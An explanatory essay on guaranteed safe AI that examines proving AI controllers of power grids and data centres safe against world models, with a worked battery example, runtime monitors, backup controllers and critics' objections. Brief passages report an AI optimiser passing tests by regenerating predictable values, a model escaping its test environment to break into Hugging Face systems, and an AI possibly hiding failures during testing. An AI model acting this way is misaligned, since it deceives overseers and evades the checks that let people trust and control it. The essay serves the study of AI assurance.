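# Verifying AI controllers against detailed models of power grids and data centres

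## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers use mathematical argument, not just testing, to show that an AI system will stay within stated limits. Such an argument needs a mathematical description of whatever the system acts on. Nobody has one for the whole world, but engineers have long modelled installations such as power grids and data centres, and some AI safety researchers propose to start there. They would model one installation, define what counts as safe, and let an AI control the installation only after proving that it stays safe in the model under the AI's control.

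Grid batteries are a natural candidate for AI control. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) suggests that AI could make better decisions about when storage charges and discharges. Dalrymple wrote it as director of a programme on the idea at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Batteries in Great Britain already do part of this job under a fixed rule. In the Dynamic Containment service, they counteract deviations from the grid's normal frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The National Energy System Operator (NESO) sets out the rule in its *Testing Guidance (DC, DM, DR)*. The battery does nothing while the frequency is within 0.015 Hz of 50. Its response grows to 5% of contracted power at a deviation of 0.2 Hz, then rises linearly to full power at 0.5 Hz, with full delivery within one second. Following this rule needs no AI, but it is harder to decide how much energy to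 sell now and how much to hold back for a disturbance that may never come. A controller that sells too much leaves the battery empty when the grid needs it.

A hypothetical battery of 50 megawatts (MW) shows how the proposal would deal with this. NESO's tests require full output for 15 minutes, so suppose the *safety specification* is that sales never take the stored energy below the amount needed for those 15 minutes. The *world model* is one equation, in which the stored energy falls each minute by the energy delivered plus losses of at most a tenth of that energy. Fifteen minutes at full output then uses at most 13.75 megawatt-hours (MWh), and one minute uses at most 0.92 MWh. The AI can choose any output, except that a rule blocks sales whenever the battery holds less than 14.67 MWh. The *verifier*, the procedure that checks the controller against the specification, needs only a line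 of algebra. A battery that starts the minute with at least 14.67 MWh ends it with at least 13.75 MWh, and a battery holding between 13.75 and 14.67 MWh sells nothing, so its stored energy doesn't change. No sequence of choices by the AI can therefore take the stored energy below 13.75 MWh, and proving this doesn't require examining the AI's internals.

### The definition and its levels of rigour

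*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of the proposal. An AI system qualifies as guaranteed safe if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for it, and each of the three meets a condition. The specification must express the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a limit on a probability, or some comparable assurance. The world model must cover every future effect of the AI and its environment that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.

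A policy $\pi$ turns past observations and actions into a choice of action. A world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification $\psi(\pi, m)$ is a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates it, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. The model returns a set because engineers cannot always say how likely a behaviour is. The paper's example is people, and another plant's control software would be a good one for grids. In such cases the model lists the possibilities without weighting them, and the verifier has to check that the system passes under every one.

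Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how rigorously it is done. World models run from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no explicit model, only unstated assumptions in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which developers test by checking that it gives due credence to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models, and at level 4, someone has formally verified the model as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. An example is "never command more than 50 MW". The paper puts hand-written models at level 4 or 5. That looks too high for a grid simulator, which engineers derive from physics and compare with measurements but do not formally verify. By the paper's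 own wording, it belongs nearer level 3.

Specifications have eight levels, numbered 0 to 7. The first three are no specification at all (0), the intuitions of human judges (1), and a natural-language text that a black-box AI interprets (2). Level 3 is a hand-written formal statement of a limited property. The higher levels are logical formulas that use neural networks to represent hard concepts (4), specifications that an AI assembles from parts humans have audited (5), hand-written statements of comprehensive properties (6), and a complete encoding of everything people might want (7). Grids are appealing largely because level 3 is already useful there. An older NESO text defines "unacceptable frequency conditions" as a steady frequency outside 49.5 to 50.5 Hz, or a temporary excursion that fails to return to that range. A frequency limit can be written without formalising "harm", but it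 also leaves out most of what people mean by harm.

The scale for verifiers has eleven levels. Levels 1 to 3 are tests, which are improvised at level 1, standardised at level 2 and randomised from a template at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are fuzzing, in which a tool keeps altering its inputs to provoke a failure. At level 5 the tool also has access to the system's internal states. Levels 6 and 7 add a guarantee that the search would eventually cover every input if it ran forever. At level 8 the developer also knows how much a finite search has left uncovered. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is short enough for a person to read. The paper recommends level 8 or higher for systems that need a strong guarantee. It also allows developers to mix levels within one system, which is practical but easy to abuse, since a level 9 proof against a level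 1 simulator inherits all the simulator's errors.

*Soundness* means never erring on the dangerous side. A bound on the probability of failure is sound if the true probability is no higher. A model is sound, or a sound over-approximation, if it allows everything the real system can do, perhaps along with things it cannot. If it allows too many impossible behaviours, safe controllers will fail verification. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's programme thesis of May 2026, defines a *certificate* as a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property of interest and which is far easier to check than to find. One kind, the barrier function, assigns a number to every state, at or below zero for all permitted starting states and above zero for all unsafe ones. If no allowed move can take the number from zero or below to above zero, no trajectory from a permitted starting state reaches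 an unsafe one. For the invented battery, 13.75 minus the stored energy is such a function. People may be unable to write one by hand for a neural network that controls a grid, and Ammann plans to have AI search for it and a small trusted program check the result.

### What a proof establishes

A simulation, a statistical estimate and a proof can each lead to the conclusion that "the frequency stays above 49.5 Hz", but the conclusion means something different in each case. A single run of a grid simulator, with a 1,400 MW loss at a given moment, produces one trajectory, which settles only that case, and only if the simulator is accurate. If a thousand runs with randomly drawn conditions produce no violation, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided that real conditions follow the same distribution as the simulated ones. That assumption can fail. Dalrymple and colleagues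 give the example of a car that has driven a million miles safely but may do worse once other drivers grow used to it and drive more aggressively.

A proven bound applies even to cases that nobody has tested. For example, it might guarantee that the frequency never falls below 49.5 Hz from any starting frequency between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz, for any loss up to 1,400 MW. In *Safeguarded AI*, the first version of the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple (2024) presents this as the main difference from current practice, in which evaluators examine a finite set of prompts. He wants a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

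Even so, the bound is proved for the equations, and the proof covers the real grid only if the equations allow everything the grid can do. The proof about the invented battery is correct, but a real battery could still violate the bound. The equation assumes that an idle battery holds its charge exactly, whereas real cells leak, so a battery left idle just above the floor would drift below it. Checking the algebra would not reveal this. Engineers call checking the algebra verification and checking that the equations fit the real system validation. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, summarises verification as the question "did I build the system right?" and validation as "did I build the right system?"

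Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a property proven over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This bound falls quickly for controllers that act often. A controller that acts every second takes 86,400 steps a day, so with $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the guaranteed probability for a single day is about 92%. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a billion, it is 99.99% for a day and about 97% for a year, but it is unclear how anyone would establish so small an $\varepsilon$.

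This explains the interest in *bounded* models, which have limits of scope, time and error. The scope limit defines which part of the world the model covers and under what conditions, such as one battery site and its grid connection at outdoor temperatures up to 40°C. The time limit might be an hour, after which the controller must be verified again or switch to a safe mode. A shorter time limit also makes the proof easier. The error limit is how far reality can differ from the model's prediction. NESO's tests accept battery output within 3% of the contracted maximum, and a bounded model would need a figure of this kind that holds throughout its scope, not only on the day of the test. A runtime monitor compares live measurements with the model, and a simpler backup controller takes over when they disagree.

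Machine-learning researchers also use "world model" to mean an internal representation that an AI learns to predict its surroundings. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that such models usually leave uncertainty bounds, operating assumptions and safety constraints outside the representation. A model that predicts very well may therefore still be of little use to a verifier.

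### Grids and data centres in brief

*AI for the Grid*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes grid stability as the ability to keep voltage and frequency within safe limits through sudden changes. Frequency is practically the same across a connected grid. It falls when total demand exceeds total supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Voltage varies from place to place, so it can be dangerous in one region even when the grid's frequency is perfect.

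Inertia slows the fall in frequency when a power station fails, because the spinning machines that remain give up some of their kinetic energy. The initial rate of fall is $f_0 \Delta P / 2E$, where $f_0$ is 50 Hz, $\Delta P$ the lost power and $E$ the stored energy. NESO has proposed to lower the minimum inertia it maintains from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds. At the lower figure, a loss of 1,400 MW would start the frequency falling at 0.34 Hz per second, compared with 0.29 at the higher one. With no response, the frequency would drop below 49.5 Hz in about a second and a half, so the one-second requirement on batteries is reasonable. A loss of this size is also realistic. EDF, the energy company, describes the Viking Link cable from Denmark tripping while it carried 1,400 MW, with batteries responding inside the first second. In another cable failure, on a windy 22 December when few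 gas plants were running, the frequency dropped to 49.3 Hz and batteries exported as much as 1,226 MW for a full minute, according to analysts at Modo Energy.

Inertia is useful but not essential. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, written for the energy regulator Ofgem, Bell (2026) observes that any store of energy will do if it is large enough and the system can draw on it fast enough. He is more worried about protection relays, the automatic switches that disconnect equipment in abnormal conditions. Some disconnect small generators when the frequency changes quickly, because a rapid change can mean that the local network has separated from the main one. If a disturbance elsewhere triggers them, the grid loses more supply when it is already short. Other relays disconnect customers when the frequency falls too far, and on today's grid they would also disconnect local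 solar and wind plants. Relays matter for modelling because they can cause sudden jumps in a system that otherwise changes smoothly.

Solar, wind and battery plants connect to the grid through power electronics, and engineers call them inverter-based resources. Their behaviour in the first moments of a disturbance depends largely on software, whereas a steam turbine's depends on its mass and magnets. A software update can therefore make an existing model wrong even if the hardware hasn't changed. Bell recommends steps to secure NESO's access to detailed models of such equipment and proper management of updates to its controller software.

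A data centre is smaller than a power grid and has one owner, but it joins several systems that affect one another. Its computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Cooling plant carries the heat away with air or liquid, and a controller sets fan speeds, pump flows and supply temperatures to keep the chips below their temperature limits. Power usually comes from the grid, with batteries to cover an interruption until generators take over. Software schedules the computing jobs, so the load can change much faster than the cooling plant can respond. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a university project on coordinating batteries, vehicles and heat pumps, links the two sectors through work on data centres that cap their processors' power to support grid frequency. When Dalrymple and colleagues use a data centre as an example, their specification covers the efficient allocation of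 computing power under business agreements, compliance with legal limits such as compute caps, and protection against break-ins, none of which a proof that the chips stay cool would address.

### Advice and direct control

An AI that recommends a battery schedule to an engineer needs a different kind of assurance from one that sends the command itself. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on language models in this field, deals mostly with advisory uses. Its central rule is that a language model should never be the source of a number. The model plans the task and explains the result, while established solvers compute the power flows and check the limits. Ammann allows for both advice and direct control. The first option is certified decision support, in which each recommendation comes with a guarantee relative to a formal model. The second is a closed loop of main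 controller, runtime monitor and backup controller, where the certificate has to cover the behaviour of all three together. An engineer can act as a safeguard only when there is time to read the recommendation, and a frequency event does not leave enough time.

Direct control does not require verifying a whole frontier model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that such models are too large and open-ended to be the right target, and points instead to guarantees about a neural controller combined with a model of the plant it runs. The word "verifier" is also used for checks much weaker than a proof. In *GridAnchor* (2026), the verifier is a layer between AI agents and the grid that scores the agents' claims against the physics, flags suspect ones with a statistical test, and repairs the final command if it still looks wrong. Its model of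 the physics is a linear approximation around one mid-load operating point. This check may well catch many bad commands, but it falls short of level 8 on the scale above.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI hold that a proof against an audited model, backed by a monitor and a fallback, can justify giving an AI direct control of critical infrastructure. Critics hold that nobody can specify safety in the real world, or model that world, well enough for such a proof to justify this. The electricity industry relies on trials of the actual equipment (NESO accepts no simulated results when it tests batteries for its response services), on narrow limits to what any controller may do, and on simple backups. How closely do today's models match real grids and data centres? Can anyone guarantee a limit on the remaining error? Can a verifier check a usefully large neural network against a usefully detailed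 model? How long would this take, and who would supply the data? If the approach worked for a battery, how much would that show about AI systems whose surroundings nobody can model?

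## The case for starting with infrastructure

Grid operators run some power stations below full output so that these can make up for a sudden loss of supply. They also often keep gas plants running when renewable energy is plentiful, because gas is more predictable. Dalrymple, writing in June 2025, a few weeks after the Iberian blackout, argues that operators have to be this cautious because they don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout. An AI that followed weather, demand and equipment minute by minute could run the grid with less spare capacity, and it might also spot a transformer whose oil or insulation is wearing out. He thinks AI models are improving fast enough for this, but that operators don't have a good reason to trust them.

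Dalrymple wants mathematical proof to supply that reason, and the case for seeking it first in infrastructure comes down to seven premises:

1. Scientists and engineers understand the physics of power grids and data centres.
2. Instruments measure the quantities that describe their condition.
3. Operators already rely on models to run them.
4. Engineers can express "safe" as limits on voltage, frequency and temperature.
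5. Tests cover only a small share of the conditions a controller could meet.
6. Better control would be worth a lot of money.
7. One model can serve many controllers.

Premises 1 to 4 explain why a proof is feasible, premise 5 why testing is not enough, and premises 6 and 7 why anyone would pay for the work.

### Which domains suit the method

Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the method is best suited to domains that scientists understand well and that chaos does not dominate. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until prediction fails. The method is also less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their choices average out. For example, the electricity demand of a million households is fairly regular, even though nobody can predict when one household will boil a kettle. She names electrical grids, supply chains,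 and research and development as good fits. Research is a surprising inclusion, since a project can depend on one scientist's decision. She excludes chatbots because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying a safe answer seems intractable.

Other proponents draw the boundary less firmly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with Ammann and her co-author Ben Goldhaber, Goldhaber agreed only that chatbots are not suitable yet. He described an "oil spot strategy" that starts where modelling is tractable, as in physical infrastructure, and spreads outwards. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined an offer to co-author the framework paper, objects to this kind of flexibility in a comment on Ammann's reply. He complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but current or near-future AI when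 arguing that it is important. His complaint does not weaken the case for grids, but it is a good reason not to assume that what works for a grid will work elsewhere.

ARIA used similar criteria in its August 2024 call for proposals, though it has since made cybersecurity its initial focus. It wanted problems that are hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts", not because the science is unsolved or the phenomenon is hard to measure. It also wanted problems that come in a range of sizes, so that a team can start with an easy case and work up. Grids fit this well because a team could model one battery, then a substation, a region and a country.

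The premise about physics would gain support if a model built from physical equations correctly predicted disturbances it had not been tuned on. It would lose support if investigators of real disturbances kept finding mechanisms missing from the models, or if the outcome depended on manufacturers' software that operators cannot inspect. *Provably Safe AI* (Omohundro and Goldhaber, 2024) also calls for researchers to codify each engineering discipline formally and ground it in fundamental physics. It lists this as work to be done, so even where engineers know the physics, they may not have it in a form that a verifier can use.

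ARIA's call gives some reason to doubt that operators always know what is on their networks, because its list of possible tasks for AI includes keeping network models up to date as people install rooftop solar panels. Ammann answers that a model doesn't need complete data, because it can work with limits instead of exact values. An operator who knows only that a district has between 20 and 30 MW of solar panels can ask for a proof that covers every value in that range. This approach depends on whether operators can put reliable limits on what they don't measure, and whether those limits are narrow enough for a useful controller to pass verification.

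A model can also leave out detail. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. The developers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. The robot is evidence that a crude model can be useful, but a proof requires a certified bound on the model's error, which Ammann acknowledges this approximation lacks.

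Operators' existing reliance on models is also weaker evidence than it first appears. In the interview, Ammann compares AI with bridge building, saying that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now state a very small probability of collapse for a given load. But bridge designers get much of that assurance by making the bridge stronger than their calculations require, while Dalrymple hopes to save money by reducing the grid's margins. Operators' reliance on models would be good evidence for the premise if they already act on a model's answer when the grid is close to a limit. If they routinely add a large allowance for error, they probably do not trust the model to the precision that a proof would need.

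### From a sentence to a formula

One of Dalrymple's examples of a safety requirement is "never let voltage drop below X level". To make it precise, engineers have to say where, for how long, under what conditions and with what probability. In words, the requirement might become: whatever permitted state the grid starts in, and whichever of the listed disturbances occurs, the probability that the voltage at any monitored point falls below X during the next $T$ minutes is at most $p$. As a formula:

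$$\forall \theta \in \Theta: \quad P_{\theta,\pi}\big(\exists\, i \in N,\ \exists\, t \in [0,T]:\ v_i(t) < X\big) \le p$$

Here $\pi$ is the controller, $N$ is the set of monitored points, and $v_i(t)$ is the voltage at point $i$ at time $t$. Each $\theta$ is one combination of starting state and disturbance, and $\Theta$ is the set of combinations the guarantee covers. The probability is over whatever remains random once $\theta$ is fixed, such as small changes in demand.

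Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives a general template for such claims: if condition $A$ holds at time $t_0$, the probability that condition $B$ holds at time $t_1$ lies in a stated range. Here, $A$ is that the grid starts in a permitted state, $B$ is that no voltage has fallen below X so far, and the range runs from $1-p$ to 1. Because $B$ refers only to the state at $t_1$, the model has to include the lowest voltage so far as an extra state variable.

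In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro explains that proofs generally work with enclosures, which are sets guaranteed to contain the actual behaviour. For voltage, an enclosure could be a range of values at each moment. When $p$ is zero, the requirement holds if the bottom of the range stays at or above X from time 0 to $T$.

The values of $T$ and $p$ mean little separately. Dalrymple mentions nuclear standards that often require less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year. If $T$ is 15 minutes, a year contains 35,040 such periods, so guaranteeing that annual limit requires a $p$ of about three in a billion. Goldhaber's example for power infrastructure is a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the specification. If that chance applied to each 15-minute period, the annual risk could reach about 3.4%.

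Choosing $\Theta$ is harder. A short circuit pulls the nearby voltage close to zero until a relay disconnects the faulty line, whatever the controller does. Short circuits are common enough that $\Theta$ should include them, but then no controller can meet the requirement as Dalrymple words it. Engineers would have to allow brief dips, for example by counting a violation only when the voltage stays below X for more than half a second.

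A controller could also satisfy this formula in harmful ways, such as raising the voltage dangerously high or keeping it up by cutting off a town. Engineers would therefore need to add an upper limit on voltage and a separate requirement to keep customers supplied. Similarly, if the formula for a data centre limited only chip temperature, a controller could satisfy it by switching off the servers.

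Dalrymple's thesis includes another kind of specification, which compares the AI's actions with doing nothing. The AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had not acted. This avoids blaming a controller for damage that a storm would have caused anyway. But on a grid that needs constant control, doing nothing could cause a blackout, and almost any action would look harmless by comparison. The existing control system would be a fairer baseline.

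Incident records could show whether limits of this kind cover the conditions that lead to failures. The premise is well supported if past blackouts followed breaches of written limits and left enough time for a controller to act, but the limits omit something important if grids have collapsed within seconds while every listed quantity was in range.

### What testing misses

The first of Dalrymple's three objections to relying on tests is that they can't cover every combination of conditions. A controller might pass tests for equipment failures in many kinds of weather, yet fail when a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud reduces solar output. In a grid with 1,000 components that can fail, there are about 166 million ways for three to fail together. Testing each under 100 combinations of weather and demand, at one second per run, would take a single computer more than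 500 years. A thousand computers could finish in about six months, but they would need about 130 years to test every set of four failures.

His second objection is that fixing one failure can create another. Suppose tests show that an AI wrongly shuts down a power plant when demand is high. Engineers might add a rule against shutdowns above a certain level of demand, and that rule could later prevent a necessary emergency shutdown.

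The third is that tests cannot provide quantitative guarantees. Random tests can bound the failure rate when real conditions match the simulated ones, but not in his own example, a cyberattack that makes several substations fail at once, because attackers do not time their attacks at random. Ammann adds in The Cognitive Revolution interview that an advanced AI might hide its failures during testing. A proof about the finished controller would not depend on the intentions of the AI that designed it.

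Proofs handle combinations of conditions better than tests do, but only for conditions included in the model. If engineers include transformer heating, cloud cover and air temperature, each with its full range, they don't have to foresee the particular heatwave that combines them. If they leave out transformer heating, the proof will miss the failure just as the tests did. Proofs about attackers have the same limit. Omohundro and Goldhaber propose demonstrating that an adversary with specified capabilities cannot push a system into a specified unsafe state. But Omohundro warns that a real adversary may undermine the model's assumptions, for example by tampering with the manufacture of steel beams to make them weaker than engineers expect. On a grid, an attacker could falsify sensor readings.

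Researchers could test this premise by running a verifier on controllers that have already passed thorough tests. If it found violations that the tests had missed and that could happen on a real grid, the case for proof would be stronger. If it found very few, or if controllers in service mostly failed for reasons outside the model, proof would add little to good testing.

### Savings and reuse

Dalrymple puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at over £3 billion a year, while ARIA (2024) puts it at £7 billion for 2022/3. Both are total costs, and AI could save only part of them. ARIA's call for proposals sought applications worth billions in total, whereas Ammann now writes of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Saving £300 million would cut Dalrymple's figure by about a tenth. Some balancing costs arise because power lines cannot carry enough electricity to where customers need it,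 and better software can only partly solve that problem. Omohundro and Goldhaber also want to make infrastructure harder for hostile people or AI systems to attack.

A bigger doubt about the savings is that a controller verified against a sound model may need as much spare capacity as operators hold today, because such a model errs on the side of caution. A fair trial would compare the existing control system with an AI that keeps whatever margin its proof requires. If the AI still costs less to run, the economic premise holds; otherwise, operators have little reason to switch.

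Detailed models are expensive to build, and proponents expect to spread the cost over many uses. Ammann argues in the interview that developers can reuse and improve a world model and specification, whereas they have to repeat their evaluations for every new AI model. Omohundro and Goldhaber suggest building a library of safety specifications that engineers can combine and adapt. Each new controller would still need its own proof, but engineers would not have to model the site again.

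How much work engineers save by reusing a model depends on how long it stays accurate. Records from one site over several years could show how much of the model engineers kept when they replaced the controller, and how much they rewrote because of new servers, batteries or inverter software. If maintaining a model takes nearly as much work as building one, reuse saves little. An error in a shared model also affects every controller that engineers verify against it.

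## The case against: a proof about a model is not a proof about the world

Proponents and critics agree that a proof holds only "relative to the world model", as Dalrymple and colleagues put it, but they disagree about how much such a proof is worth. Andrew Dickson made the sceptical case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a shorter version in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* with both in mind. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs, likes formal methods but complains that papers about them claim too much.

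### Landers and bridges

Dickson's main example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, and in a passage that Ammann quotes, Dickson points out that a short circuit or a defective transistor could still have stopped the program. He adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. Dickson thinks that improvement is worth having, but he doesn't count it as a guarantee of safety, because people want to know whether the rover will land.

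Omohundro answered him with the example of bridges. People use about five million of them, many have stood for centuries, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. Engineers achieve this with design rules, equations and tables of material properties, and they know when each one applies. Omohundro wants to write the rules in a formal language such as Lean, so that an AI can prove that its design follows them. His idea of a guarantee combines this mathematical proof with a long record of bridges that followed the rules and stayed up. People are willing to drive across bridges because of that record, which is not mathematical.

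Another participant in that discussion pointed out that the rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agreed that current practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and he sees this as a reason for stronger proofs.

An AI can cause this problem without being hostile. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI optimiser that was asked to speed up a data store. It made the store about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but only by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them. A battery controller that maximises profit would behave similarly if its model slightly understated the losses. Human operators who rarely let the battery run low might never notice the error,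 but the AI would encounter it often because it would run the battery down to its minimum charge whenever prices were high. A good safety record under human operators is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate near its limits, where an optimising controller will spend much of its time.

### Errors in the model

Krentsel and colleagues at UC Berkeley distinguish three gaps. The requirement gap lies between what people want and what they have written down. The model gap lies between the modelled environment and the real one. The evaluation gap appears when a checker passes a system that breaks the written requirements even within the model. A sound proof closes the evaluation gap but leaves the model gap open, because reasoning within a model cannot reveal what it omits. A more detailed model may still have omissions. Engineers can test the real system instead, but some of the most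 important conditions, such as large outages, are too costly or risky to create on purpose.

In one of the paper's examples, from July 2026, evaluators had assumed that an OpenAI model's test environment was isolated from the internet. The model found an unknown flaw in the software it used to fetch packages, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had proved the environment safe, but a proof that assumed isolation would not have prevented the attack. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes a more general version of this criticism of Dalrymple and colleagues. If every model of the world in the class that the AI works with is wrong, a controller can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic in reality.

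Ammann replies that a model must be accurate but need not be exact, so it can use ranges in place of unknown values. This answers the complaint that models are always approximate, but it doesn't help if a range is wrong or the model leaves out a mechanism.

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. A vacuous one is true but useless, such as a model in which grid frequency can be anything from 0 to 100 Hz. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro gives an example of how calculated ranges become too wide. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but a method that treats the two terms as unrelated gives a range of −1 to 1.

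The same thing could happen on a grid. Suppose a solar plant's output varies between 0 and 30 MW, and a battery absorbs exactly what the plant produces. The net output is always zero, but the crude method gives a range from −30 to 30 MW. A verifier could split the plant's range into 30 pieces of 1 MW and check each one separately, which would reduce the error to 1 MW in either direction. With ten plants that vary independently, though, there would be about 590 trillion combinations to check. Better methods avoid some of this work by tracking which quantities move together. Hatfield-Dodds's word is too strong for small systems, since the one-equation battery model gives a narrow and useful limit once its losses are bounded correctly. Nobody can settle by argument whether it is also too strong for a whole grid.

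He also praises runtime monitoring in his comment, but says it would be pointless if developers believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair objection to anyone who promises safety without conditions, and Dickson reads the proponents as promising failure rates of 0%. Ammann denies this. For her, a proof that the probability of overheating is at most 1% is also a guarantee, and it depends on the model. It therefore makes sense to keep checking whether the model still fits the real system.

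Krentsel and colleagues accept that engineers can close both the requirement gap and the model gap when the problem has explicit bounds. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. The specification is one line of arithmetic, and the model can include all 65,536 pairs of inputs. But the proof covers only the arithmetic. To guarantee the circuit's timing, power consumption or heat tolerance, engineers would have to extend the model to physical behaviour, and the model could again be wrong. The important properties of a battery or a cooling system are all physical, so engineers can collect strong evidence that such a system stays within its modelled limits, but they cannot prove it.

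### Unknown starting conditions

Dickson argues that a proof about a physical system needs detailed and complete data about the system's initial state, and that collecting that data is often the hardest part of modelling. To predict whether a new virus is harmful, he says, scientists would have to simulate a human body over several years, yet mapping one millionth of a brain took 1.4 petabytes of data.

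Ammann agrees that predicting how often a particular patient will cough would require an impossible amount of measurement. Guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people would require less measurement. Scientists would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. The check would be conservative, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. She admits that even this check is beyond current abilities.

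The battery from the first section is a simpler example of how a proof can handle an uncertain starting state. Its controller stops selling when the stored energy falls below 14.67 MWh. If the meter can be wrong by up to 0.5 MWh, engineers can raise the threshold to a reading of 15.17 MWh. The original proof still works, because the true value is at least 14.67 MWh whenever the controller sells. The engineers give up 0.5 MWh of potential sales, but they don't need to know the exact state. But if the meter drifts until it is wrong by 1 MWh, the battery could hold only 14.17 MWh when the reading is 15.17. One more minute at full output could then take it down to 13.25 MWh, which is 0.5 MWh below the limit.

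Ranges work less well for settings than for quantities. A protection relay may have either of two settings, and an inverter may run the old software or the new. If nobody has recorded which of two settings each of 20 relays uses, the verifier has to consider 1,048,576 combinations, and the worst of them may be so bad that no controller passes. The verifier also covers only the settings on its list, so a proof needs a complete list of the ways engineers might have configured the equipment, though not the complete data about the starting state that Dickson says it needs. An operator can compile such a list far more easily for one battery site than for a national grid.

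### Short guarantees

Dickson expects that formal methods will at best give guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour, and only over short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees would still be useful, because operators can renew them by verifying the controller again before each period ends.

A short proof can give permanent protection. The battery proof covers a single minute, but it shows that a battery starting at or above 13.75 MWh also ends the minute at or above that floor, so the proof applies again to every later minute. This doesn't work if the specification has no requirement about the state left for the next period. For example, a verifier might correctly confirm that grid frequency will stay within limits for the next 15 minutes, even though the controller will empty every battery in the fourteenth. Nothing would then be left for a disturbance in the sixteenth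 minute, so the verifier couldn't give the same guarantee for the next period.

Ammann proposes verifying that the system remains recoverable, meaning that a simpler backup controller could still bring it to safety. The verifier may then need to look only two steps ahead of the AI's current action. But working out which states are recoverable requires a long-term guarantee about the backup controller. This is easier to get than one about the AI, since the backup is simpler, but it depends on the same model of the grid.

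Renewal also has to be fast. If verifying the next 15-minute period takes ten minutes, the verifier must start from a prediction of the grid's state ten minutes ahead. The prediction is less certain than a measurement, so the proof has to cover a wider range of starting states. A grid operator that misses the deadline has to keep supplying electricity while it waits for the new proof, whereas a data centre can pause computing jobs.

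A new proof against the old model also repeats any error in that model. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it. The controller can also change its surroundings. *Epistemic Traps* warns that verifying one fixed combination of policy and model does not rule out an AI settling into a stable but harmful pattern as it interacts with its environment. The warning applies most clearly to an AI that continues to learn, but a fixed battery controller could have a similar effect if traders learned to anticipate its sales. Engineers therefore need to compare the model with recent measurements each time they renew the guarantee. If they do this, and the system has a safe state to fall back on, short guarantees are not a serious problem.

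### Undecidability

Some critics argue that the mathematics of computation rules out this kind of verification. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, builds on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The paper concludes that any procedure for certifying the safety of highly general AI systems will sometimes make a mistake, miss a safe system or take an impractical amount of time. It also concludes that when an AI system rewrites its own code, no algorithm can determine from the system's current certificate whether the certified property will survive the next change.

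Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from verifying a particular one, just as someone can solve $x + 2 = 5$ without a general method for solving equations. If the controller is fixed, the model has finitely many states and the number of steps is limited, a computer could in principle check every case. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed, finite system is decidable, though possibly intractable, and that developers can certify narrow AI systems.

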